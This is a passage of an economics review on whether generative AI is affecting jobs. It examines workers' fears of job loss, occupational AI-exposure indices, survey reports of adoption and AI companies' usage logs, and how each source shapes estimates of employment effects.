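The outcome $y_{ot}$, such as the (logged) number of job advertisements for occupation $o$ in month $t$, depends on lasting features of the occupation ($\alpha_o$), conditions affecting every occupation that month ($\delta_t$) and other influences ($\varepsilon_{ot}$). $D_o$ is the dose, either exposure or predicted adoption, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 0 before December 2022, the first full month after ChatGPT's release, and 1 from then on. The number of interest, $\beta$, measures how much more the outcome changed in occupations with a bigger dose.

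The advertisements come from Lightcast. The Current Population Survey, which interviews the same people in consecutive months, shows how many moved from work into unemployment or out of the labour force. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a score from Anthropic's report *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026). The score combines what language models could do with how people actually use them. The table shows the estimated effect of ten points more predicted adoption, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

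| Outcome | Score based on tasks alone | Anthropic's score, which includes usage |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | −2.7% (−8% to +3%) | −11% (−17% to −3%) |
| Moves from work into unemployment, per month | +0.14 points (−0.10 to +0.37) | +0.24 points (−0.23 to +0.71) |
| Moves from work out of the labour force, per month | +0.03 points (−0.11 to +0.17) | −0.01 points (−0.31 to +0.28) |

In the researchers' preferred version, which uses tasks alone, no effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. The intervals rule out a fall in advertisements of more than about 8% and a rise in moves into unemployment of more than 0.37 points a month. The second limit is loose: only about 1.1% of workers make that move in a normal month, so an increase of a third would still fit the data.

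Workers' fears could also be accurate. Workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21%, and those in less exposed ones put it at 16%. At a constant monthly rate over two years, that is 0.98% and 0.72% a month, a gap of about 0.25 points. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed quarters of occupations was 0.20 points, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.58, which includes both no effect and the gap workers expected. The method measures only differences between occupations, so it can't detect job loss that AI causes equally in all of them.

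A bigger problem is that the data end too early to test the predictions fully. The vacancy data end in February 2025, before the survey had asked anyone about losing their job to AI. The unemployment data end in November 2025, more than a year before the earliest predictions expire in early 2027. The predictions from March 2026 don't expire until March 2028. So the paper's conclusion that the fears "are not borne out" is too strong, and it is fairer to say that the records don't yet confirm them.

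Workers can also suffer without being laid off, and a count of layoffs would miss those who keep their jobs but can no longer find better ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that job-finding and job-switching have fallen more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption than among other groups since language models arrived.

### The exception

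With Anthropic's score, job advertisements fell by 11% for every ten points of predicted adoption, a result significant at the 1% level. The paper's introduction and conclusion report no effect under either score, which is true of moves out of work but not of job advertisements.

Hartley and colleagues discount the 11% because the score reflects actual usage. If firms under pressure to cut labour costs turn to AI, the occupations they employ will show both high usage and fewer advertisements, even if AI caused none of the decline. This worry is reasonable, and a similar problem arises because Claude's users are heavily concentrated in computing. Software companies hired unusually fast in 2021 and cut back in 2022 as interest rates rose, so advertisements for programmers would probably have fallen after ChatGPT's release anyway. Repeating the estimate without computer occupations would show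 how much of the 11% comes from them.

But the same facts also fit a real effect. A score based on tasks alone treats an occupation as exposed even if hardly anyone in it uses AI. If AI reduces hiring only where people use it, that score would understate the effect and Anthropic's would measure it more accurately. If the researchers' explanation is right, firms cutting costs would probably lay people off. Moves into unemployment show no clear rise under Anthropic's score, but the interval is too wide for this to be strong evidence against the explanation. The intervals for the two vacancy estimates also overlap, so the estimates may not disagree. The 11% is weak evidence that AI is reducing hiring, but it is still worth considering.

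### Do people know when their job is at risk?

A better test is to ask people about their risk of losing their jobs and then follow them over time. *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior* (Stephens, 2003) found that expected job loss predicted actual job loss, even after accounting for the usual demographic risk factors.

*Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (Hendren, 2017) used 26,640 answers from American workers with an average age of 56. On average, they estimated a 15.7% chance of losing their job within a year, but only 3.1% lost it. Each extra percentage point of stated risk was associated with only 0.08 points more actual risk, so a worker who said 50% was about four points more likely to lose their job than a similar worker who said zero. Among those who said zero, 1.9% lost their job.

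Some of this pessimism arises because errors push the average answer up when an event is rare, as Hendren notes. If the true risk is 3%, a careless answer can be far too high but at most three percentage points too low.

Workers in other countries also tend to overestimate their risk, though those who report a higher risk are more likely to become unemployed. In Britain, *Job Insecurity and Wages* (Campbell, Carruth and colleagues, 2007) found that 17.6% of workers who thought unemployment "very likely" in 1996 experienced it by the next year's interview, compared with 2.3% of those who thought it "very unlikely". In Denmark, *Subjective Unemployment Expectations and (Self-)Insurance* (Hartmann and Leth-Petersen, 2023) matched 11,511 people's survey answers to their official records. Each extra point of stated risk went with 0.3 points more unemployment, a much stronger link than Hendren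 found, but people still overestimated their risk year after year.

Even workers who are very confident they will lose their job often keep it. Karahan, Moore and Pilossoph (2019) report on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics that 10% of people who lost their job had put the chance above 80% beforehand, compared with 2% of those who stayed employed. If 5% of workers lose their job in a year, only about one in five of those who put the chance above 80% would lose theirs.

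Not every study finds that individuals have special knowledge of their own job prospects. Balleer, Duernecker and Forstner (2026) report that in Germany, the gap between a person's expectations and the actual rates doesn't help predict what happens to that person.

These studies mostly cover ordinary times, when few people lose their jobs. East Germany after reunification is a closer parallel to the mass disruption that people fear from AI. Emmler and Fitzenberger (2021), in *Temporary Overpessimism*, found that in 1991 nearly half of East German workers expected to lose their job within two years, and about 31% did. In West Germany, 4% expected to and 7% did. East Germans were too pessimistic, but they were right that the disruption was enormous. Their expectations of job loss fell over the 1990s, partly because the economy stabilised and partly because they learned that trouble at their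 firm didn't always mean losing their own job.

If workers overestimate their risk of losing a job to AI as much as Hendren's workers overestimated their risk of job loss, about 4% would lose their jobs to AI, not 20%. If they overestimate it only as much as the East Germans did, about 12% would. Even 4% would be more than six million American workers in two years. Neither estimate is very reliable, though, because both groups were predicting job loss of any kind, which is easier than predicting job loss from a technology that has cost few people their jobs so far.

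### Worry is growing

Surveys by the Federal Reserve's regional banks show more worry about AI, though they measure it differently. For *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Boston Fed, Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) added questions to the New York Fed's survey, a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 household heads. Workers counted as worried if they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of agreement with "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI". The share who were worried rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% in December 2025. With around 800 workers in each round, the margin of error on the change would be under three points, so the rise is probably real. Among respondents with a doctorate, the share rose from zero to 14%.

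This 10% is a share of workers and the 20% from Hartley and colleagues is an average probability, so the two don't conflict.

Workers are more worried about other people's jobs than about their own. In December 2025, 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. The Philadelphia Fed found a similar gap that winter among 2,632 employed adults. 63% agreed that AI was affecting the job market, while 27% agreed that it was affecting their own job or career opportunities. This gap can be rational, because if everyone expected their industry to cut one job in twenty, nearly all of them could still reasonably expect to keep their own.

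In the Boston Fed's results, 21% of workers who were neutral about whether AI had made them more productive feared for their job, after adjusting for industry, age, education and other traits. The share was 6% both among those who strongly disagreed that it had and among those who strongly agreed. The group that strongly agreed is small, at 6% of the sample or fewer than 80 people, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that seeing AI do their work makes workers afraid. Using AI a lot without getting much out of it may worry them more.

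### Foresight or misreading?

Hartley and colleagues leave open whether workers are correctly forecasting job losses that haven't happened yet or misreading their own experience. Workers may be right, because employers take time to act. A programmer may see in January that AI can write most of the team's code, but the company may not change its budget, contracts and hiring plans until the following year. Another reason to think workers may be right is that fear of job loss rises with AI use within the same broad occupational group, where workers face fairly similar conditions.

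Workers may misread the threat AI poses to their jobs. Someone who sees AI draft a report may overlook the time spent deciding what should go in it and answering for it afterwards. METR's programmers misjudged how much AI helped them even on work they had just finished. Fear can also spread from other people. Hartmann's *Subjective Unemployment Expectations and Precautionary Behavior* found that job loss among Danish workers' peers strongly predicted the workers' own expectations of unemployment, and Campbell and colleagues found the same for people whose closest friend was unemployed. A friend's layoff can be a real warning to someone in the same industry, but it can also just be upsetting.

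Interviewing the same workers again at the end of the two years would help to show whether their fears came true, especially if researchers could link the answers to earnings and unemployment records, as in Denmark. Suppose that 12% of the workers who put their risk above 50% had lost their job by March 2028, compared with 4% of similar workers in the same occupations who put it below 5%. The fears would then have helped to predict who lost their job, even though the fearful workers greatly overestimated their risk. If both groups had lost jobs at the same rate, the fears would not seem to predict job loss. Researchers would still have to work out whether AI was the cause, because a recession could also lead to more job losses in the fearful group.

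A fall in average fear would be much harder to interpret. Workers might have learned that they were safe, as many East Germans did. But in a survey that interviews a new sample of employed people each quarter, average fear would also fall if the most frightened workers had lost their jobs as they expected.

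## Do self-reports agree with predictions of which occupations are exposed?

Hartley and colleagues found a large fall in job advertisements with one exposure index and no clear effect with another, so it matters whether these indices pick out the right occupations. One check is to compare them with workers' reports of using AI. The best indices explain about half of the differences in adoption between occupations, but very little of why one person uses AI for a task when someone else doing the same task doesn't.

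### Building an index

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues built the most widely cited index of exposure to AI in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, each belonging to one occupation, and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for the task without making the result worse. A task is directly exposed and scores 1 if ChatGPT alone could do this. It is classed as needing extra software if only software built around a language model could. All other tasks score 0.

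There are three versions of the index, which give tasks that need extra software no credit, half credit or full credit. The researchers mainly use half credit, because somebody has to invest in the software first. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task scores:

$$E_o = \frac{\sum_t w_t \, s_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of task $t$, and the weight $w_t$ is 2 for tasks that O*NET marks as core and 1 for supplemental ones. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary customer service job with five tasks, using invented ratings and weights.

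| Task | Weight | Rating | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a bill | 2 | Directly exposed | 1 |
| Keep records of complaints | 2 | Needs extra software | 0.5 |
| Refund money | 2 | Not exposed | 0 |
| Pass on unresolved grievances | 1 | Needs extra software | 0.5 |
| Check whether a policy covers a loss | 1 | Directly exposed | 1 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.5 and the weights to 8, so the occupation's exposure is 56%. It would be 38% with no credit for extra software and 75% with full credit. This choice also matters for real occupations, whose scores from human raters average 14% with no credit, 30% with half credit and 46% with full credit.

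The result is a share of listed tasks, not of working time, so the score would be the same whether explaining bills took up most of a representative's day or ten minutes of it. The cut-off also makes small disagreements look large. If one rater thinks AI would save 45% of the time on a task and another thinks 55%, the first rating is 0 and the second is 1.

The raters were the researchers, contractors experienced in judging OpenAI's models, and GPT-4. People and GPT-4 gave the same label to between 66% and 82% of tasks, depending on the version. The contractors knew language models well but not necessarily the jobs, and mostly didn't see which occupation an activity belonged to. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) says the scores measure what was technically feasible in early 2023, and that people using them haven't always repeated the original paper's caveats.

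*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) measures an occupation's exposure by how much the text of patents overlaps with descriptions of its tasks. Webb first tried the method on software and industrial robots, and found that employment and wages had fallen in the occupations it marked as highly exposed. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) extends an index by Felten and colleagues that matches the abilities an occupation requires with progress on AI benchmarks. Some newer indices use AI companies' usage logs.

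Measures of occupational exposure can differ widely. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combined several sources into one corrected score. Ratings by GPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 had a correlation of 0.96 with that score, while Webb's patent score had a correlation of 0.07. This doesn't prove the patent score wrong, because AI ratings probably make up much of the combined score.

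### The survey they are tested against

The most detailed test uses the Real-Time Population Survey, in which Bick and colleagues ask workers about the ten main activities of their occupation. The four rounds with these questions include nearly 14,000 workers.

The survey has to place workers in the right occupation, because that determines which ten activities they see. As a worker types a job title, the survey suggests matches from a list of more than 40,000. About 40% of workers choose one. Software offers the rest five likely occupations, and the researchers drop the 4% of workers who reject all of them.

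The sample resembles the workforce fairly well even before weighting. In the survey, 74% of adults aged 18 to 64 had been at work in the previous week, compared with 72% in the official Current Population Survey, although the share who were unemployed was more than twice as high (7.5% against 3.4%). The shares of workers in 22 broad occupational groups correlated with the official shares at 0.85. After weighting, the occupational shares match almost perfectly, but that isn't independent evidence that the sample is representative, because the weights include occupation.

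The answers are also stable across rounds. Adoption rates by task in the November round correlated with those in the other rounds at 0.73 to 0.76, slightly below the correlations of about 0.8 for occupations. By the usual formula for repeated measurements, a correlation of 0.82 between single rounds implies that noise makes up only about 5% of the variation in occupation figures that combine four rounds. So if an index explains half of that variation, sampling noise accounts for little of the other half. Errors that people repeat in every round, such as overlooking AI inside other software, could still account for some of it.

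### How much the indices explain

The table shows how much of the variation in reported adoption each index explains. A figure of 50% means predictions based on the index have half the squared error of always guessing the average adoption rate.

| Index | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, no credit for extra software | 5% | 7% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, half credit | 40% | 34% |
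| Eloundou and colleagues, full credit | 50% | 44% |
| Felten and colleagues (2021), abilities and AI progress | 53% | not available |
| Webb, patents | 23% | not available |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), suitability for machine learning | 1% | not available |

Bick and colleagues give a range of 5% to 53% across occupations, which leaves out the 2018 index. That index concerns an older kind of AI, so its failure isn't surprising. The best predictor, the Felten index, is more surprising because it dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It probably does well because it separates desk work from physical work, and generative AI is mostly useful at a desk. The indices do worse at telling office jobs apart, which is harder.

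### Where the predictions miss

To find the occupations whose adoption rates differed most from predictions, Bick and colleagues fitted a line relating adoption to the full-credit version of the Eloundou index. The predicted figures below are the adoption rates on that line.

| Occupation | Reported adoption | Predicted adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% |
| Medical secretaries | 17% | 61% |
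| Data entry keyers | 27% | 56% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Chief executives | 80% | 52% |
| Special education teachers | 71% | 39% |
| Construction equipment operators | 61% | 20% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49% | 21% |

Clerical workers use AI much less than their exposure predicts. Bick and colleagues suggest that standardised procedures, compliance rules and confidential data limit their use, and that they may have weaker technical skills or less to gain from working faster. Chief executives and teachers have more freedom to decide how they work, which makes it easier to try a new tool. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey doesn't measure autonomy or company rules, so they remain guesses.

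Workers may not notice the AI in their help-desk software, which could also explain part of the clerical gap. The 31-point gap for customer service representatives is unlikely to be due to chance. If representatives are as common in the survey as in the workforce, the survey includes about 200 of them, which gives a margin of error of around six points.

The high figures for construction equipment operators and laundry workers are more doubtful. The analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where the margin of error can be 22 points either way, and a list of the largest prediction errors will tend to include chance results. Some respondents may also have chosen the wrong occupation or ticked boxes at random. Bick and colleagues remove respondents who answer too fast or look like bots, but some careless answers will get through in an opt-in panel. For these occupations,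 the index is probably more accurate than the self-reports.

Evidence from Germany suggests that the gap between exposure and adoption isn't limited to one American panel. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared exposure with AI use reported in a representative survey of German employees, and found that exposure alone explained only 14% of the differences in adoption between occupations. The paper's own index, which also considers whether using AI for a task is profitable, explained almost 60%. Even when AI is good at a task, a firm gains little from using it if workers also do the task well and cheaply, or if the AI is costly to use.

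The 60% is partly a result of the method, because the researchers infer the cost of using AI from which workers adopt it. An index that includes information about adoption should predict adoption better than one that doesn't. Still, the argument helps explain how an index could be right about what AI can do in a call centre but wrong about how many people there use it.

### Same task, different people

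Most of the variation in AI use is between workers in the same occupation, which no occupational score can capture. A worker's detailed occupation explains about 18% of the variation in whether they use AI at work, and the best exposure scores explain 8% or 9%. More than 80% of occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only about one in six has a rate above 70%, and no task does.

Bick and colleagues also looked at 55,634 pairs of a worker and one of that worker's tasks. The task explained 11% of the variation in whether the worker used AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this to 13%, and adding each person's general tendency to use AI across all their tasks raised it to 44%. So some people use AI for much of their work, while others with the same tasks use it for none.

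The researchers think learning is one reason. People who were already using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, although early adopters may just be keener. In a stricter test, people were more likely to use AI for a task if it was popular for their other tasks, by about 5 to 7 points for every 10-point rise in AI use on those other tasks. But when the researchers compared only people in the same detailed occupation, there was too little variation for a reliable estimate.

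Part of the 44% may also reflect how people fill in questionnaires, since some tick every box and others as few as possible, whatever their work is like. Employers also play a part, since some buy AI tools for their staff and others ban them. The survey can't separate these influences, but a company's payroll or software records could.

### When a different AI does the rating

Language models now produce most new exposure ratings, because rating thousands of tasks by hand is slow. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models apply the Eloundou method to the same tasks. The models agreed on as few as 57% of the labels, and average exposure varied by a factor of 3.6. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that this range was 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks, and that one model rated 3% of occupations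 as high risk while another rated 51% that way.

*Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (Yin, IZA World of Labor, 2026) describes the 14% and 51% as shares of occupations, but they are shares of tasks. The mistake is easy to make, and it greatly changes what the figures mean.

The choice of rater also changed conclusions about jobs. Yin and colleagues used the scores in a difference-in-differences analysis of employment. At county level, one model's ratings implied that AI had significantly reduced employment, while another's gave a small positive estimate that could be due to chance. A researcher who used only one model could not have noticed this disagreement.

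Other studies find much closer agreement between models. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had three models score how easily a company could train AI to do each task through reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and gets feedback on its results. The models' scores for occupations correlated at about 0.97. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) also used three models and found correlations above 0.9 between their scores for occupations, although some models consistently gave higher scores than others.

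The different methods may explain much of the contrast. Both of these studies average several finer ratings, so a small difference of opinion doesn't change a task's score from 0 to 1. Some of the agreement is also about easy cases. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, 44% of tasks score zero because they need a human body, and any two models agreed on whether a task needs one for about 94% of tasks. Models can agree about physical jobs such as roofing and dishwashing and still disagree about office jobs such as paralegal work.

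Exposure scores also depend on the age of the model that assigns them. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) finds that older models scored tasks about 0.1 lower on average than their successors. Switching to an older version changed which roles looked most exposed more than switching between different companies' current models did. It is therefore safer to use an index to rank occupations than to estimate what share of work is exposed, and to check the ranking with several models.

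### Levels and changes

Dominski and colleagues tried to build an index of AI exposure that keeps up with the technology. They split O*NET's tasks into 99,157 smaller steps and had three models rate each step for four stages of AI: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. The models rated how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the step alone, and whether a person would still have an advantage. Average exposure across occupations rose from 12 points out of 100 in the first stage to 45 in the last.

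They then compared the scores with generative AI adoption in 141 occupations from Bick and colleagues' survey. Exposure to AI agents correlated with adoption at 0.57. The correlation was higher for the rise in exposure between the machine-learning and agent stages (0.71), and higher still for the rise from chatbots to reasoning models (0.77). One likely reason is that exposure to older machine learning is almost uncorrelated with generative AI use (−0.01), so subtracting it removes irrelevant variation. A job whose tasks older machine learning could already handle may have a high score today without having gained much from chatbots.

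Changes in exposure correlated with adoption more strongly than levels did within Dominski and colleagues' index, but not in general. The full-credit Eloundou index, which is a level, correlated with adoption in the same occupations at 0.73, about as well as most of the changes. The test also pools adoption over the four rounds into a single period, so it shows that workers in occupations with a big rise in exposure use AI more, but not that their use grew when exposure did.

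The agreement may also be partly circular. The models that rated the tasks date from 2025 and 2026, and their training text probably included a lot about which occupations use AI. If a model rates programming as highly exposed partly because its training text described programmers using AI, the ratings will match the survey better than a true forecast would. Yin and colleagues raise a related objection, that the technology being studied is also the measuring instrument. The original Eloundou ratings are less prone to circularity because they predate most AI adoption.

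### Which to believe, and about what

When an exposure index and a survey differ on AI adoption, the survey is usually the better guide because the index estimates what AI could do, not what people do with it. The main exceptions are occupations with few respondents and jobs where AI is hidden inside other software.

Neither exposure predictions nor self-reported adoption can show task displacement. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps a worker and AI that takes the work away. A customer service representative who uses ChatGPT to write emails in half the time works in an exposed occupation and counts as an adopter, but still writes the emails. If the employer then moves all the billing calls to a chatbot, neither measure will necessarily rise, and reported adoption may fall if the company no longer needs the representatives who used AI most.

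Low reported adoption is not a sign that an occupation is safe. Data entry keyers have the highest score of any occupation in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, at 76 out of 100, and insurance claims clerks score 70. These scores suggest that companies could train AI to do much of this work without a person, though they aren't forecasts of job loss. In Bick and colleagues' survey, only 27% of data entry keyers and 34% of insurance claims clerks said they used generative AI, compared with 80% of chief executives.

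## Do self-reports agree with the usage logs of AI companies?

Workers' self-reports of AI use agree poorly with AI companies' usage logs at the level of individual tasks. This is weak evidence that workers misreport, even though logs don't depend on anyone's memory. Different companies' logs also agree poorly with one another, and most of the mismatch between self-reports and logs seems to come from how researchers count and label conversations and from who uses each product.

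### How conversations become task shares

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each use AI to sort a sample of conversations into O*NET's categories, then publish the percentage in each category. However, the companies count different things.

Anthropic counts whole conversations. For *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues used software to match each of a million conversations to one of nearly 20,000 O*NET task statements, narrowing from broad headings to specific tasks. The conversations came from free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, the consumer website, and excluded business customers. Because O*NET tasks belong to particular occupations, the match also gives each conversation an occupation, which may not be the user's own. For example, a nutrition question from someone planning dinner may count towards dietitians.

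OpenAI counts individual messages, so a conversation with 15 messages weighs 15 times as much as one with a single message. According to Bick and colleagues, its software uses each message and the ten before it to assign the message to one of 332 O*NET activities, which are broader than tasks and common to several occupations.

Microsoft counts conversations but lets each one match several of the 332 activities, dividing its weight equally among them. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to conversations that Americans had with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, between January and September 2024. It labels each conversation twice, once for what the user wanted to do and once for what the AI did. If a user asks how to print a document, the user is trying to operate office equipment and the AI is training a person to use it. In 40% of conversations,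 the two sets of labels had no activities in common. Bick and colleagues use the labels for the user's goal, which are closer to what workers report.

### Why equal adoption gives unequal shares

A task's share of conversations depends on more than how many people use AI for it. Bick and colleagues write the relation as

$$c_t = \frac{\omega_t \, a_t \, n_t}{C}$$

where $c_t$ is task $t$'s share of all chats, $\omega_t$ is its share of all work, $a_t$ is its adoption rate, $n_t$ is the number of chats it takes to get help with the task once, and $C$ is the total number of chats. Workers' answers give an estimate of $a_t$, while the logs give $c_t$.

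Suppose the workers in an office use AI for only two tasks, and for 40% of the work in each. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Replies to customers | Spreadsheet repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of work per week | 300 | 100 |
| Share done with AI | 40% | 40% |
| Pieces done with AI | 120 | 40 |
| Messages per piece | 2 | 12 |
| Share of all messages | 33% | 67% |
| Share of all conversations | 75% | 25% |

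Usage logs and surveys can give different results and all be correct, because they measure different things. For the same group of workers, spreadsheet work could account for twice as much AI use as writing replies if a company counts messages, but only a third as much if it counts conversations. A survey of those workers could show the same adoption rate for both tasks.

Shares also make it hard to follow one task over time, because they always add up to 100%. In the figures Yin and Ogut compiled, computing's share of consumer conversations with Claude rose from 28% in the December 2024 release to 36% in the August 2025 release, as Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code. The share for office and administrative work fell about six points. Office workers may have used Claude as much as before, or more, while programmers' use grew faster.

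For the same reason, logs can't show AI's total effect on productivity unless researchers add an estimate from elsewhere. If every task needs the same number of chats, the gain is

$$a \sum_t c_t \, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the productivity gain on task $t$ and $a$ is the share of all work that people do with AI. Suppose the logs imply an average gain of 30% on the tasks people bring to AI. The economy gains 3% if people use AI for a tenth of all work and 9% if they use it for three-tenths. The logs contain nothing about work done without AI, so $a$ has to come from a survey.

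### The comparison

To put their survey into the same form as the logs, Bick and colleagues counted every case in which a worker reported using AI for a task, then calculated the percentage of those cases in each of the 332 activities. The table shows how well the survey and the three companies' logs agree, first for all 332 activities and then for O*NET's broader groupings.

| Sources compared | 332 activities | 37 categories | 9 categories |
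|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Anthropic's logs match the survey better than they match Microsoft's logs, even in the detailed comparison. If the logs were accurate and the workers were wrong, the logs should instead agree with one another and differ from the survey.

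Grouping activities into broader categories brings OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs much closer to the survey. The same piece of work may fall under neighbouring activities in the logs and the survey, and this disagreement disappears when both activities belong to one category. The 0.94 between OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because one large category can dominate a comparison of only nine. Microsoft's logs remain different however broad the categories. Their most common activity is gathering information, at 23% of use, perhaps because Microsoft's chatbot grew out of a search engine.

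Part of the disagreement may come from timing, since people's use of AI changed a lot between the earlier and later data. The survey answers are from August 2025 to May 2026 and the OpenAI data were released in February 2026, but the Anthropic data were released in March 2025 and the Microsoft conversations are from 2024.

The sources agree more on which activities are common than on how common they are. When Bick and colleagues compared only how the activities ranked, the correlations between the survey and each company's logs rose to between 0.35 and 0.57, and the correlations between different companies' logs rose to between 0.62 and 0.69. The ordinary correlations are lower mainly because of a few very large categories. For each company, a single activity out of 332 accounts for at least half of the total squared difference between its logs and the survey.

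### The editing problem

These are the activities with the largest share in at least one source.

| Activity | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Workers whose occupation includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gather information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
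| Direct organisational operations or activities | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

Editing accounts for 15% of OpenAI's chats, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it. Far more workers edit, but O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a report. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a contract would report using AI to draft legal documents, but the log would probably show editing.

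Bick and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with sorting conversations into O*NET's categories, because the right category depends on the purpose of the work, which the text of a chat may not show. In their example, an economics professor asks for help analysing data. O*NET would class this as researching a topic in the professor's field, but the software will probably choose "analyse data to identify trends", an activity that O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. A few plainly worded categories therefore collect conversations from every occupation. The ten largest activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the logs but 22% in the survey.

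Economist David Deming, who worked on both this survey and OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that white-collar workers in different industries use ChatGPT for similar things. Educators' work messages were most often for documenting and recording information, ahead of teaching, and salespeople's were most often for making decisions and solving problems, ahead of selling.

The survey also has distortions, in the opposite direction. It shows each worker only ten activities, so the lawyer can't report editing even if that is their main use of ChatGPT. It also counts each activity once, however often the worker uses AI for it, which makes AI use look more evenly spread than it is. A programmer who asks for help with code fifty times a day and with a staff rota once a month adds one case to each activity. The largest activity in the survey, "direct organisational operations",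 gives very little idea of what the AI did.

The logs are better at showing what people ask AI to do, but tracking AI's effects on jobs requires knowing whose job each request is for and which part of that job it belongs to. The survey is better at showing this, and anyone who builds an occupational score only from logs has to guess it.

OpenAI has since tested how well a user's occupation can be guessed from their tasks. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, analysed more than 800,000 work messages from Americans whose occupation they knew from the role given at sign-up for ChatGPT Business. Of these messages, 61.5% concerned generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8% concerned tasks from the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned tasks from a different one. Guessing the occupation from the task would have been wrong for 43.5% of the messages that weren't generic, and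 for 77% of those from customer service and similar staff.

These users aren't typical of the workforce, and those who send more messages have more weight in the results. But this is the most useful of the log studies for checking surveys. It also relies on self-reports, because it identifies users' jobs from what they told OpenAI.

### Whose conversations are in the logs

Even if every conversation were labelled correctly, it would still be unclear who had each one. Computing accounts for 32% of Claude's consumer conversations but only 3.4% of American jobs. In the February 2026 data that Yin and Ogut analysed, its share was 52% among businesses that connect their own software directly to Claude, which they call the enterprise channel. Food preparation and serving accounts for 8.8% of jobs but only 0.7% of consumer conversations.

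Claude's consumer logs contain about 12 times as many conversations per worker for computing as for office work, and differences in adoption explain only a small part of this gap. In the late-2024 survey figures that Yin and Ogut use for comparison, 48% of computing workers used generative AI at work, 2.6 times the 18.5% of office and administrative staff who did. The rest of the gap could arise because programmers have more conversations each, because they prefer Claude to other products, or because some conversations are mislabelled. Chin and Richmond found that fixing computer problems was among the three most common engineering tasks for every group of workers outside engineering, so some of the "computing" conversations with Claude probably come from accountants and teachers.

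Other products have a different mix of users, and none of the occupational scores Yin and Ogut built from logs had a correlation above 0.41 with workers' reports of using AI. Felten and colleagues' index, a forecast from 2021, had a correlation of 0.73 with adoption in Bick and colleagues' more recent survey rounds. The figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because the 2024 survey had fewer respondents per occupation and more random error. Still, it is surprising that the forecast matched workers' answers so much better than records of actual use did.

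### What a change of platform does to the results

Whether self-reports agree with usage logs matters because economists use logs to decide which occupations AI affects most, then check whether those occupations are losing jobs. Hartley and colleagues found an 11% fall in job advertisements using a score that Anthropic built by combining Claude's logs with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what language models can do.

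Yin and Ogut repeated their analysis of American employment from 2015 to 2024, changing only the AI score assigned to each occupation. With every set of scores, employment in higher-scoring occupations fell after 2022 relative to other occupations, but the size of the fall varied. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using Claude's consumer logs from December 2024, and 0.22 points using the logs from February 2026. Both estimates used the same employment data, which ended more than a year before the February 2026 conversations.

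That factor of 1.9 is the range across the eight scores that Yin and Ogut hadn't corrected to match the workforce, although they describe it as the range across all ten. One of the two corrected scores gives an estimate of 0.01 points, which would make the full range more than twentyfold. However, the differences between the employment estimates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The differences for wages and for the share of people in the labour force were clearer.

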